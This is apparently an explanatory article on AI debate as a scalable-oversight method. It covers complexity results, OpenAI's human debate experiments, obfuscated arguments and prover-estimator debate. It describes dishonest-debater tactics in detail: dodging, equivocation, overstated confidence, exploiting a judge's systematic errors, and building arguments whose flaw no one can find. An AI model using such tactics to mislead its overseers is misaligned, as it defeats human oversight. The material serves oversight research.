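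The protocols also assume that the honest prover can consult the oracle on every question. If the lawyer has to answer all 10,000 questions for the prover, spot checks save her no work. In practice, a model would have to predict her answers, and the verifier rejects if a single checked answer is wrong. A model whose predictions are 99 per cent accurate would pass 200 checks only 13 per cent of the time. A model that reported her first answers perfectly would have the same problem if she contradicted herself on 1 per cent of questions. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but an honest prover's mistakes would then have to be much rarer than ε.

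Nobody has proposed a way to represent a lawyer's judgement as a low-degree polynomial. A database can be represented this way, but the verifier must then use its single question to ask for a value that is not in the database. Computing that value directly requires a weighted sum of every entry, as in the example with two guarantees, so the verifier needs a trusted party to compute it. The paper describes the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. It leaves open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for spot checks.

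## Debate between two competing provers

If one bad passage among 10,000 makes a contract unacceptable, a judge who checks passages at random needs about 5,000 questions to have an even chance of finding it, but only one if an AI model finds the passage and points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other before a human judge, to give a model an incentive to point out such passages.

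### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum.

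In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement might change the judge's mind, so the debate should continue until one side can say nothing more that would change it.

The full case for Bali would include its beaches, its weather and every reply to every objection, but the debate covers only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues argue that one line can be enough if both debaters pick their strongest points, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about the opening move. For this to work, a debater who switches answers midway has to lose. A debater also has to be able to win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, however many others there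 are.

Debaters choose their own answers, unlike in competitive debating, where a debater may be assigned the wrong one. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the answer from step 2.

Some questions are too hard to settle in a debate of the permitted length, and the judge should then reward a debater who says so and can defend that claim. Suppose the question is who can force a win in a board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice claims that 100 moves won't settle it. She and Bob then play the game, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to prevent it. If he fails, her claim stands.

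### One hidden bit out of 1,024

Suppose the question is whether a 1,024-bit file contains an odd or even number of ones, which is called its parity. The debaters can read the whole file. The judge can look up any single bit but doesn't have time to look up all of them. A sample won't help her, because flipping any one bit changes the parity.

Alice starts by stating the parity of the whole file. In each round, she states the parity of each half of the block in dispute, and Bob picks the half he says is wrong, which becomes the next block. The judge checks that the parities Alice gives for the halves are consistent with her claim about the block. Two odd halves or two even halves make an even block, and one of each makes an odd block. After ten rounds the block is a single bit, which the judge looks at. Alice wins if the bit matches her claim.

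In the debate below, the file's parity is odd and Alice falsely claims that it is even.

| Round | Bits in dispute | Alice's claim about the halves | The truth | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | even, even | odd, even | 1–512 |
| 2 | 1–512 | even, even | even, odd | 257–512 |
| 3 | 257–512 | odd, odd | odd, even | 385–512 |
| 4 | 385–512 | even, odd | odd, odd | 385–448 |
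| 5 | 385–448 | odd, odd | even, odd | 385–416 |
| 6 | 385–416 | odd, even | even, even | 385–400 |
| 7 | 385–400 | even, odd | odd, odd | 385–392 |
| 8 | 385–392 | even, even | even, odd | 389–392 |
| 9 | 389–392 | even, even | odd, even | 389–390 |
| 10 | 389–390 | even, even | odd, even | 389 |

The judge looks at bit 389, finds a one where Alice said there was a zero, and decides for Bob. Alice could not have avoided losing, because whenever her claim about a block is false and her claims about its two halves add up to it, exactly one of those two claims is also false, and Bob can pick that half. If she had told the truth throughout, Bob could only have led the judge to a bit that she had described correctly.

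The debate is 31 bits long, made up of Alice's opening claim, her 20 claims about halves and Bob's ten choices. The judge reads these, does ten small additions and looks at one bit of the file instead of all 1,024. Alice and Bob must each still read the whole file and do 1,023 additions to know the parity of every block. For a file of n bits, where n is a power of two, the judge reads 3 log₂ n + 1 bits of debate and one bit of the file, while each debater takes about n steps.

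Bit 389 on its own gives no information about the file's parity. It settles the question only because Bob wanted to win and chose the halves that led to it. If the judge had picked the halves by tossing a coin, she would have caught Alice's lie with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below 2ⁿ. Bob keeps picking a range with a wrong count until only one number is left for the judge to test. For n = 200, this takes 200 rounds. The judge's part is still easy, but no real debater could compute the counts, because the best algorithm the paper cites would take more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

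### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

Let H be a polynomial-time algorithm that plays the judge. It takes the question q and the debaters' statements x₀, x₁ and so on, and outputs 1 if Alice wins. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one reply, Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁) = 1

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". In other words, she needs a statement that survives every possible reply.

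For example, the question might be whether some circuit with at most 1,000 gates gives the same outputs as a given larger one. Alice shows a small circuit, Bob replies with an input on which the two circuits differ, and the judge runs both on that input. The judge could not test Alice's circuit on every input herself, so it is not a witness of the kind NP requires.

| Number of statements | Alice can force a win when | Problems that debate decides |
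|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x₀ H(q, x₀) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| k, fixed in advance | k alternating quantifiers, starting with ∃ | ΣₖP |
| Polynomial in the length of q | Polynomially many alternating quantifiers | PSPACE |

The classes ΣₖP are the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Most theorists expect each level to be larger than the one below it, which would mean that longer debates can settle more questions, but nobody has proved this.

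The last row needs an argument in both directions. The game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula is PSPACE-complete. A fast program can therefore turn any PSPACE question into a formula for which the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes". Alice and Bob play the game on that formula, and the judge only has to evaluate it at the end.

Conversely, every problem that debate can decide is in PSPACE. A computer can go through the possible debates one at a time and reuse its memory, as it would for the game on formulas. This takes polynomial memory because each debate has polynomially many statements of polynomial length.

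The mathematics of competing provers predates the proposal to use debate for AI. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces the idea of computationally unlimited provers before a polynomial-time verifier to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues. Feige and Kilian studied two competing provers in 1997. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this work used algebraic methods to handle PSPACE in fewer rounds than a single prover needs.

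### Adding the human oracle

The argument does not depend on how H works. If H includes questions to a lawyer, Alice and Bob play the same game, and the formulas in the table still hold with the lawyer's answers as part of H. The computer that goes through every debate can ask the lawyer, who acts as an oracle, the same questions. So debate, unlike sum-check, keeps its full power relative to every oracle.

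In the earlier example, a prover claimed that the lawyer would accept all 2¹⁰⁰ versions of a contract, although she would reject exactly one. With only one prover, the judge could ask a million questions and still miss that version. In a debate, Bob names the version and the judge asks the lawyer about it once. But Bob has to find it first, which can take him 2¹⁰⁰ questions if the lawyer's verdicts follow no pattern.

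### Cross-examination and other variants

Ordinary debate has trouble with claims about objects too long to write down. Suppose a short program lists 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, and Alice claims that some assignment satisfies them all. Bob can ask her for the value of one variable after another, but she can make up each value when he asks to fit the few she has already given.

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano solved this problem in 2020 with cross-examination, which extends debate to all of NEXP. Bob may question copies of Alice as she was at the start of the debate, and no copy knows what he has asked the others. If their answers all come from one fixed assignment, Bob can name a clause that it violates. If they do not, he can show the judge two copies that contradict each other. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's verifier kept two provers from communicating for the same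 reason, but cross-examination does not use their polynomials, so it still works with an oracle.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has listed the complexity classes that various training proposals can reach if the person is a polynomial-time algorithm and the models are optimal. The table follows his updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals that reach it |
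|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable in polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Imitative amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | "Yes" answers have exponentially long witnesses | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by some program that always halts | Imitative amplification and market making, both with pointers |

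In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with the help of a model, and the model learns to imitate her answers. In recursive reward modelling, a person rates a model's work with help from other models. In market making, one model predicts what the judge will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.

To see how amplification reaches EXP, take a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps that uses far more memory than anyone could read. To find which symbol a given memory cell holds after a given step, the person asks the model about the few cells that determine it one step earlier, then applies the rule for a single step. If the model is right about one step, training on her answers makes it right about the next. The questions stay short because the step number has only about 100 binary digits.

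A pointer is a short reference to a text of any length. It lets a person work with objects she could never read in full, which is how the protocol in the last row of the table handles problems beyond exponential time.

### What the classes leave out

These results show that a judge's limited computing time need not limit what she can supervise. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. They hope the limit will be the models' ability and our ability to train them, rather than the judge's feedback.

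A proposal that reaches a larger class is not necessarily better in practice. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that Hubinger's entries are only lower bounds, so a proposal may reach a larger class than the one in its row. Cross-examination reaches NEXP only if the debaters can find a flaw in an exponentially long assignment, which is even less realistic than perfect play in ordinary debate. Cross-examination may still be useful in much smaller debates, against an opponent who makes a vague claim and later chooses whichever meaning is convenient.

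The results also assume that the judge is right about whatever she checks. Suppose she always misreads bit 700 of the file but reads the other 1,023 bits correctly. Alice can claim the wrong parity and, in every round, put the false claim in the half that contains bit 700. Bob has to challenge that half, because the claim about the other half is true. When they reach bit 700, the judge misreads it and decides for Alice, so one misread bit in 1,024 makes the verdict wrong every time Alice uses this strategy.

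Parity is an extreme case because every bit matters, but a contract in which every passage must be acceptable is similar. If a lawyer reliably misses one kind of loophole, Bob gains nothing by pointing to it. UK AISI describes systematic human error as a major problem for the correctness of debate and lists it among its open problems.

### How much of the debate the judge must read

The PSPACE theorem allows the judge to read every word. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, studies how little she needs to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits she must inspect to decide f correctly. She can take these bits from the input or the debate, and can choose each one based on the bits she has already seen. The honest debater must be able to secure the right verdict whatever the opponent does. DQC(f)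 does not include the length of the debate or the amount of work the debaters do.

Judges who read selectively also appear in earlier work. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) credits Condon and colleagues with starting the study of debate verifiers that toss coins. Their verifiers could go straight to chosen places in the debate.

In the halving debate on the 1,024-bit file, the judge reads 32 bits. She can read fewer if Alice writes down the parity of every block at once, 1,023 in all, and Bob names one that does not follow from its two halves. Bob needs ten bits to name it. The judge reads those ten bits, the parity he named and the values of its two halves, 13 bits in total. The debate grows from 31 bits to 1,033, but she never reads most of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination too, although it needs no copies of Alice.

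The judge must read at least 11 bits under any protocol. If she reads only ten, choosing each based on the previous ones, she can look at no more than 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 places across all possible debates. She would therefore never look at some bit of the file, even though flipping that bit changes the answer. The same argument shows that DQC(f) is greater than log₂ n for every function that depends on all n bits of its input. A judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

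The paper's main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

The "/poly" means the algorithm also receives a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the length of the input.

Every problem in PSPACE/poly can be decided by a debate in which the judge reads only O(log n) bits. The proof starts with an ordinary debate and a judge who decides using a circuit of m gates. The debaters argue about what that circuit would output, as they did with the million-gate circuit, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits instead of running it. Since m is polynomial in n, this is O(log n).

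For the converse, suppose a judge reads at most a·log₂ n bits for some constant a. Across all possible answers, she could look at fewer than nᵃ places in the debate, so the debaters can leave out every round she would never read, and the debate shrinks to polynomial length. The advice is a polynomial-size table of where she looks next after each answer and how she decides.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Their theorem does not support such a low figure in general, because its O(log n) bound hides a constant factor. If the original judge's circuit has n³ gates, the bound for a million bits is 63 queries, which is still very few.

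By the same bound, DQC(f) is at most log₂ s + 3 if a circuit of s gates computes f. A proof that DQC(f) ≥ log₂ n + 6 would therefore imply log₂ s ≥ log₂ n + 3, or s ≥ 8n, which would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Without new circuit lower bounds, nobody can rule out that a judge can settle every problem in P by reading fewer than log₂ n + 6 bits.

### Bits and questions to a person

The main results about debate count different costs, so their figures are not directly comparable.

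| Result | What it counts | Cost to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate decides PSPACE | Her total running time | Polynomial |
| Debate query complexity | Bits she reads from the input and the debate | O(log n) |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Questions to the human oracle, with running time counted separately | Constant, under certain assumptions |

Counting bits is a poor way to measure a lawyer's time. Suppose each hidden bit in the file is her verdict on one passage of a contract. In the halving debate she has to judge one passage, and a simple program can check the other 31 bits for her. That counts as one oracle question, or as 32 bits if her verdict is treated as a single bit, but she may have to read several thousand characters to reach that verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change their count.

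### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. They hope that, where it is true, two well-trained debaters will both settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

The PSPACE theorem does not test this claim, because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. If Alice lies, a winning reply exists and Bob finds it, however long the search takes. In the parity example, he needs only about a thousand additions. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ versions of a contract, Alice can lie without effort, while Bob may need 2¹⁰⁰ questions to refute her.

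Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models a debate in which a small advantage for truth or falsehood determines the outcome. Two debaters know which of two answers is true, and each announces an answer in turn. If they disagree, they present evidence over many rounds. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the judge's score for a false answer or 1 + λ to her score for the true one, so a positive λ makes the truth slightly easier to support. The judge picks the answer with the higher score, and each debater cares mainly about being picked.

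Both debaters give the true answer if λ is positive and the false answer if λ is negative, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to believe the other one. A small advantage is enough if the debate is long. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the false answer is ten times as likely as the true one, and λ is 0.1. The true answer overtakes the false one after 24 rounds, because 24 × 0.1 is more than ln 10.

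Adding a third debater changes the result, because two debaters who agree can present more evidence than the third, whether or not they are right. All three then give the true answer if they slightly prefer the judge to be right, and the false answer if they slightly prefer her to be wrong.

Debaters in this model can support their own answers but cannot refute anything. The model is therefore about whether truth is easier to support, which is a different premise from Irving and colleagues' claim. The judge also takes all evidence at face value, ignoring that the debaters selected it to persuade her. Still, the model shows that competition alone does not favour the truth.

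In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize the claim about lying by requiring that the honest debater be able to win within a fixed running time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The 2018 model sets no such limit, and its honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps.

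## Debaters with limited computing power

An honest debater with unlimited computing power can always find the flaw in a false argument, but real debaters have limited time. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI found that even well-prepared people sometimes could not identify the flaw.

### Debates about icebergs

The team included Irving and Christiano, who had proposed debate the year before. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful understanding but little calculation. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two debaters who understood the problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one by any means.

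Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* (2020) that their target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. They wanted honesty to have a large and systematic advantage, because a small one might disappear against better debaters.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The team therefore ran debates, looked for tricks that beat the honest side, and changed the rules to stop them.

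| What the dishonest debater did | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and changed the subject | Debaters list explicit claims and objections, and the next round is about only one of them |
| Used a vague term, then chose whichever meaning suited | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | Debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
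| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing the topic of the next round costs a debater part of the score |
| Overstated how certain a claim was | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

The iceberg question shows why vague terms were a problem. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, making the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. Nobody can copy a person for cross-examination, so the team brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement and had to say what the statement meant.

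The scoring rule dealt with a subtler trick, overstating confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest one says 99.99. In the 98 per cent of cases where the claim turns out true, the dishonest debater looks slightly better. But the rule penalises confident mistakes heavily enough that the honest estimate earns more on average.

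One remaining problem came up when Elizabeth Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure they had to squirt equally far without friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

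### One false step in a thousand

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated arguments problem. An argument for a false conclusion is obfuscated if it meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to find a flaw.
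- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

Suppose Alice gives an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. If the judge checks one step at random, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one. In the debate about the 1,024-bit file, the judge did not have to search because Bob chose the half that contained the lie each time. Here he does not know which half to choose. If he guesses, he reaches a single step after about ten choices, and the chance that it is the false one is again about 1 in 1,000.

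The judge cannot simply reject long arguments that nobody has fully checked, because honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. Suppose Alice's 1,000 steps are all correct, and Bob dishonestly claims that one must be wrong but that he can't tell which. The judge checks a step and finds it correct, as she also would in 999 out of 1,000 debates about the obfuscated argument. If she started out undecided between the two cases, that check raises her confidence in Alice from 50 to 50.03 per cent.

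An honest Alice could still win if she could show that Bob would have found a flaw if one existed. Barnes and Christiano therefore add that the problem arises only when she can't convince the judge of this.

Obfuscated arguments can be cheap to make. Let F be the false claim that Alice wants to defend, and write X ⇒ Y for "if X, then Y". She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true as far as either debater knows, and makes two claims:

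1. A
2. A ⇒ F

The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. She then splits each claim again. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If A is true, both of these are true, and if A is false, exactly one is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

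A judge might well distrust an argument built this way. Barnes and Christiano have the same reservation about their own example from cryptography, RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. An honest debater who could always tell which claim was false could find the factors, which nobody knows how to do. But the honest debater might persuade the judge that a flaw in the proof of the fast test would be much easier to find than a factor.

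The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long, and some already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

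This evidence shows that skilled people can make obfuscated arguments, but not how often those arguments would succeed. The researchers mostly tested the rules on themselves, and one of them said in the comments that they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. A reader proposed a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may suspect obfuscation because many earlier problems have taught them which approaches get messy, and a judge without that experience can't check the suspicion.

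### Why the 2018 theorem does not help

The PSPACE theorem assumes that Bob finds a winning reply whenever one exists. Bob can win against an obfuscated argument by naming the false step, but he does not have enough computing power to find it.

A liar can exploit this in counting problems. Suppose both debaters know the total count over a long range but can only estimate the count for most parts of it. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. Each time the debate splits the range, she divides the excess evenly between the halves, so both look equally plausible. After 20 splits there are about a million small blocks, and roughly eight contain an error. If Bob guesses at every split, he reaches a block with an error about once in 130,000 tries.

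Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with that much power. With polynomial-time debaters, this limits debate to MA, the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check by reading one written proof and then tossing coins. Many theorists suspect that MA is no larger than NP. Debate would then lose nearly all of its theoretical advantage over reading a written proof.

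They thought this limit mattered in practice because experts are often justified in beliefs that they could not prove to a layperson in any reasonable time. A physicist, for example, may trust a concept because it has worked in hundreds of problems, but deriving each use of it from principles the judge accepts could take far longer than solving the problem did.

One reader suggested that each debater write out a full argument in terms the judge can follow, and let the other quote from it. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Even then a judge may not have time to read them.

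### Letting the opponent choose the step

Under this restriction, doubly efficient debate aims to minimise the judge's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a debate as two provers, Alice and Bob, who argue for "yes" and "no", and a verifier. All three can query an oracle for human judgement. A prover's query represents a model predicting what a person would say. An actual person answers the verifier's queries, so only those count as human work.

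A protocol has three costs: the running time of an honest prover, the running time of the verifier, and the number of questions the verifier asks. Completeness and soundness must hold for fixed numbers c > ½ > s, with the honest prover limited to polynomial time and the dishonest one unlimited:

- Completeness: if the answer is "yes", an honest Alice makes the verifier accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
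- Soundness: if the answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps the probability of acceptance to at most s, whatever Alice does.

Suppose a program M checks a supply contract in T steps, some of which ask a lawyer whether a passage is acceptable. Alice claims that the contract passes. The debate then runs like the one about the million-gate circuit, except that some of the steps are the lawyer's answers:

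1. Alice runs M and writes out every step, including her prediction of each of the lawyer's answers.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The verifier reads only those entries. If the step follows a rule of the program, she applies the rule. If it is an answer from the lawyer, she asks the lawyer that one question. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise Alice wins.

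An honest Bob finds the wrong step by running M himself and comparing his record with Alice's. The two records are identical before the first entry where they differ, so Alice must have made a mistake at that entry.

The theorem is that this works for every problem such a program can decide in T steps. Honest provers need on the order of T log T steps, where the factor of log T comes from tracking the program's position in its memory. The verifier needs about l log T steps, where l is the length of a question to the lawyer. Running M directly could take up to T questions to the lawyer, but the debate takes at most one. For a program that runs for a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so honest debaters do about 20 times as much work as the program itself, leaving aside constant factors.

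If the verifier has to read everything the debaters write, the debaters can use the halving debate instead, with Alice stating the program's entire memory at each midpoint. For a program with S cells of memory, the verifier needs about S log T steps. The best comparable protocol with a single prover takes the verifier about S² steps, ignoring smaller factors, and cannot handle an oracle.

Obfuscation is impossible in these protocols because an honest Bob has enough computing power to check every step. He would find the flaw in the 1,000-step argument by redoing all 1,000 steps. Alice also could not merely assert that RSA-2048 has no factor below X. She would have to write out the steps of the proof, and trial division up to the square root would require testing about 10³⁰⁸ numbers.

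The protocol also covers tasks where Alice has to propose something, such as a plan with a justification. She writes down the proposal, and the debate is about a program that checks it. The theorem then covers NP and MA relative to the human oracle, which is the limit Barnes and Christiano identified. It shows that the judge needs to do very little work up to that limit, but it does not raise the limit. It also leaves out the computation needed to find the proposal, because it assumes the honest prover is given one.

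People answer the verifier's question only during training. Once the models are in use, Bob still examines Alice's work, and users trust her output unless he objects.

### When people disagree

Lawyers often disagree about whether a passage is acceptable, so a more realistic oracle answers "yes" to each question with some probability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a program reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. One of its questions to the oracle is whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, and Alice predicts that three-quarters of people would say it does.

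The program needs a definite answer before it can continue, so the debaters toss a coin with a 75 per cent chance of "yes". Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If they pick 0.62 and 0.81, the result is 0.43, which means "yes" because it is below 0.75. The coin has the right odds as long as either of them picks at random. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The verifier then asks many people that one question and checks whether the share who say "yes" is close enough to her probability.

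A poll cannot detect very small errors, and a dishonest Alice could shift a million probabilities by a tiny amount each. The theorem therefore requires the program to be K-Lipschitz, which means that for any other oracle O′,

|Pr[M says "yes" with O] − Pr[M says "yes" with O′]| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

Suppose a program surveys 1,000 people who are all certain to answer "no". If it reports the answer of one person chosen at random, K need only be slightly above 1. Giving everyone a 0.1 per cent chance of saying "yes" raises the program's chance of reporting "yes" by only 0.1 percentage points. If the program instead reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, the same change raises that chance from 0 to 43 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that such a result is hardly worth computing, because an error about one person can reverse it.

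| Model | Honest debater's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | Unlimited | Polynomial in T |
| Doubly efficient, fixed answers | T log T | Constant |
| Doubly efficient, random answers | K² T log T | K² |

The table omits constant factors. With random answers, the verifier accepts at least 60 per cent of the time when the answer is "yes" and at most 40 per cent of the time when it is "no". Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens that difference. The researchers verified a slightly different version of this theorem in Lean.

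Any program with T steps satisfies the condition with K roughly equal to T, but then K² questions would be far more than T. The debate saves human work only if K is well below √T, which is 1,000 for a program with a million steps. The constant factor is also very large. With K = 1, the poll in the published protocol needs about 20 million human answers to one question. That number does not grow with the length of the program, and a tighter proof could probably reduce it a great deal.

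### Work that no one can write out

The theorem applies only when the honest side can carry out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. It also assumes that the debaters predict people's judgements very accurately, an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may overestimate models' ability. In the version with fixed answers, a dishonest Bob wins if he finds one wrong prediction, even if it doesn't affect the result. If an honest Alice predicts 10,000 judgements, each with a 99.99 per cent chance of being right, she has only a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right.

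A more basic objection is that AI systems may reach good answers by reasoning no person can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post on the same model of debate, replies that human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations. On a standard assumption, translating one into the steps of the other makes it at most polynomially longer. But the post grants that this may be useless in practice. An AI system might answer quickly with a rule of thumb learned from its training data, while an argument people could judge might be as long as the data.

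The reply also proves less than it seems to, because checking every step inside a neural network would confirm only what the network computed, and the contract it wrote could still be unfair.

The natural remedy is to expand only the disputed part of the argument. Suppose a model settles a legal question in 10,000 steps, each a quick judgement, and that justifying one judgement to a lawyer takes another 10,000 steps. A full record justifying every judgement would have 100 million steps. In a two-stage debate, Alice writes out the 10,000 quick judgements, Bob disputes one, and Alice expands only that one. The two records together have 20,000 steps.

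The problem of obfuscated arguments returns here. The debaters may be unable to answer some questions by quick judgement, but Alice can claim answers to them anyway. If one of her 10,000 claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob has one chance in 10,000 of disputing the false one. To be sure of finding it, he would have to expand them all, which again takes 100 million steps. In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether some intermediate model could give the honest side an efficient strategy without requiring a full record that people can check.

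The follow-up post explores one way for Bob to expose a bluff. If Alice claims to know which ranges contain a factor of a large number, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of her, which does not know the primes, the same kind of question about the product. Bob can prove any false answer wrong because he knows the factors. This requires him to make questions that he knows the answers to and that Alice cannot distinguish from the real ones.

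Bob can't always create a puzzle whose answer he already knows. In the post's counterexample, the puzzle gives one string and asks for another that produces a required output when the two are hashed together. With a good hash function, it is hard to find even one such pair of strings. If Bob can choose the required output, though, he can pick both strings first and hash them to get it.

A commenter raised a second difficulty: the fresh copy could just say "I don't know". One of the post's writers replied that this would count against Alice only if Bob's question were provably about as hard as the original, and that they did not know how to formalise that condition usefully. Later protocols drop the planted questions and instead restrict debate to arguments whose conclusions still hold despite small errors.

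## Arguments that tolerate errors

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical method suits a certain kind of data. She and the judge agree to accept the claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so at least 17 of her 66 must be bad. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones are bad, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a bad one.

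If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper reverses the conclusion. If Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and he must check all 50 to be sure. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which uses both examples, argues that people should be very suspicious of an argument this delicate when every step depends on fuzzy human judgement.

A decomposition splits a claim into sub-claims and gives a rule for deriving the answer to the claim from the answers to the sub-claims. It is stable if a few wrong answers to sub-claims cannot change the answer to the claim. A majority rule is fairly stable when 66 of 99 sub-claims are true. Requiring all 10,000 passages of a contract to be acceptable is as unstable as possible, because one wrong answer about a passage can change the answer to the claim.

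### Prover-estimator debate

In earlier debate protocols, Bob had to choose which step to attack, and obfuscated arguments work because he cannot tell which step is false. In June 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposed giving that choice to Alice. She is the prover, and Bob is an estimator who only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

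1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on the answers drawn for earlier ones.
4. A random draw turns each of these probabilities into a "yes" or "no", and the agreed rule turns the results into an answer for the whole claim.
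5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, a human judge answers it.

In each round, Alice's reward depends on the gap between Bob's earlier probability for the claim and the answer from step 4, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". She gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named and loses if it was wrong in the other. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random one. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw with Bob's opening probability matches her answer.

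Say the claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of 30 per cent. Alice says this is too low and offers three true sub-claims, any two of which would establish the claim. If Bob gives each of them 90 per cent, they imply a probability of 97 per cent for the claim, and Alice gains 0.67 on average for exposing the inconsistency. Bob can stay consistent by giving each about 36 per cent. Alice then gains nothing on average in that round. She next picks a sub-claim and says 36 per cent is too low. The judge confirms the sub-claim is true, and she gains 0.64. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so this gain outweighs any earlier losses.

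### When nobody can find the flaw

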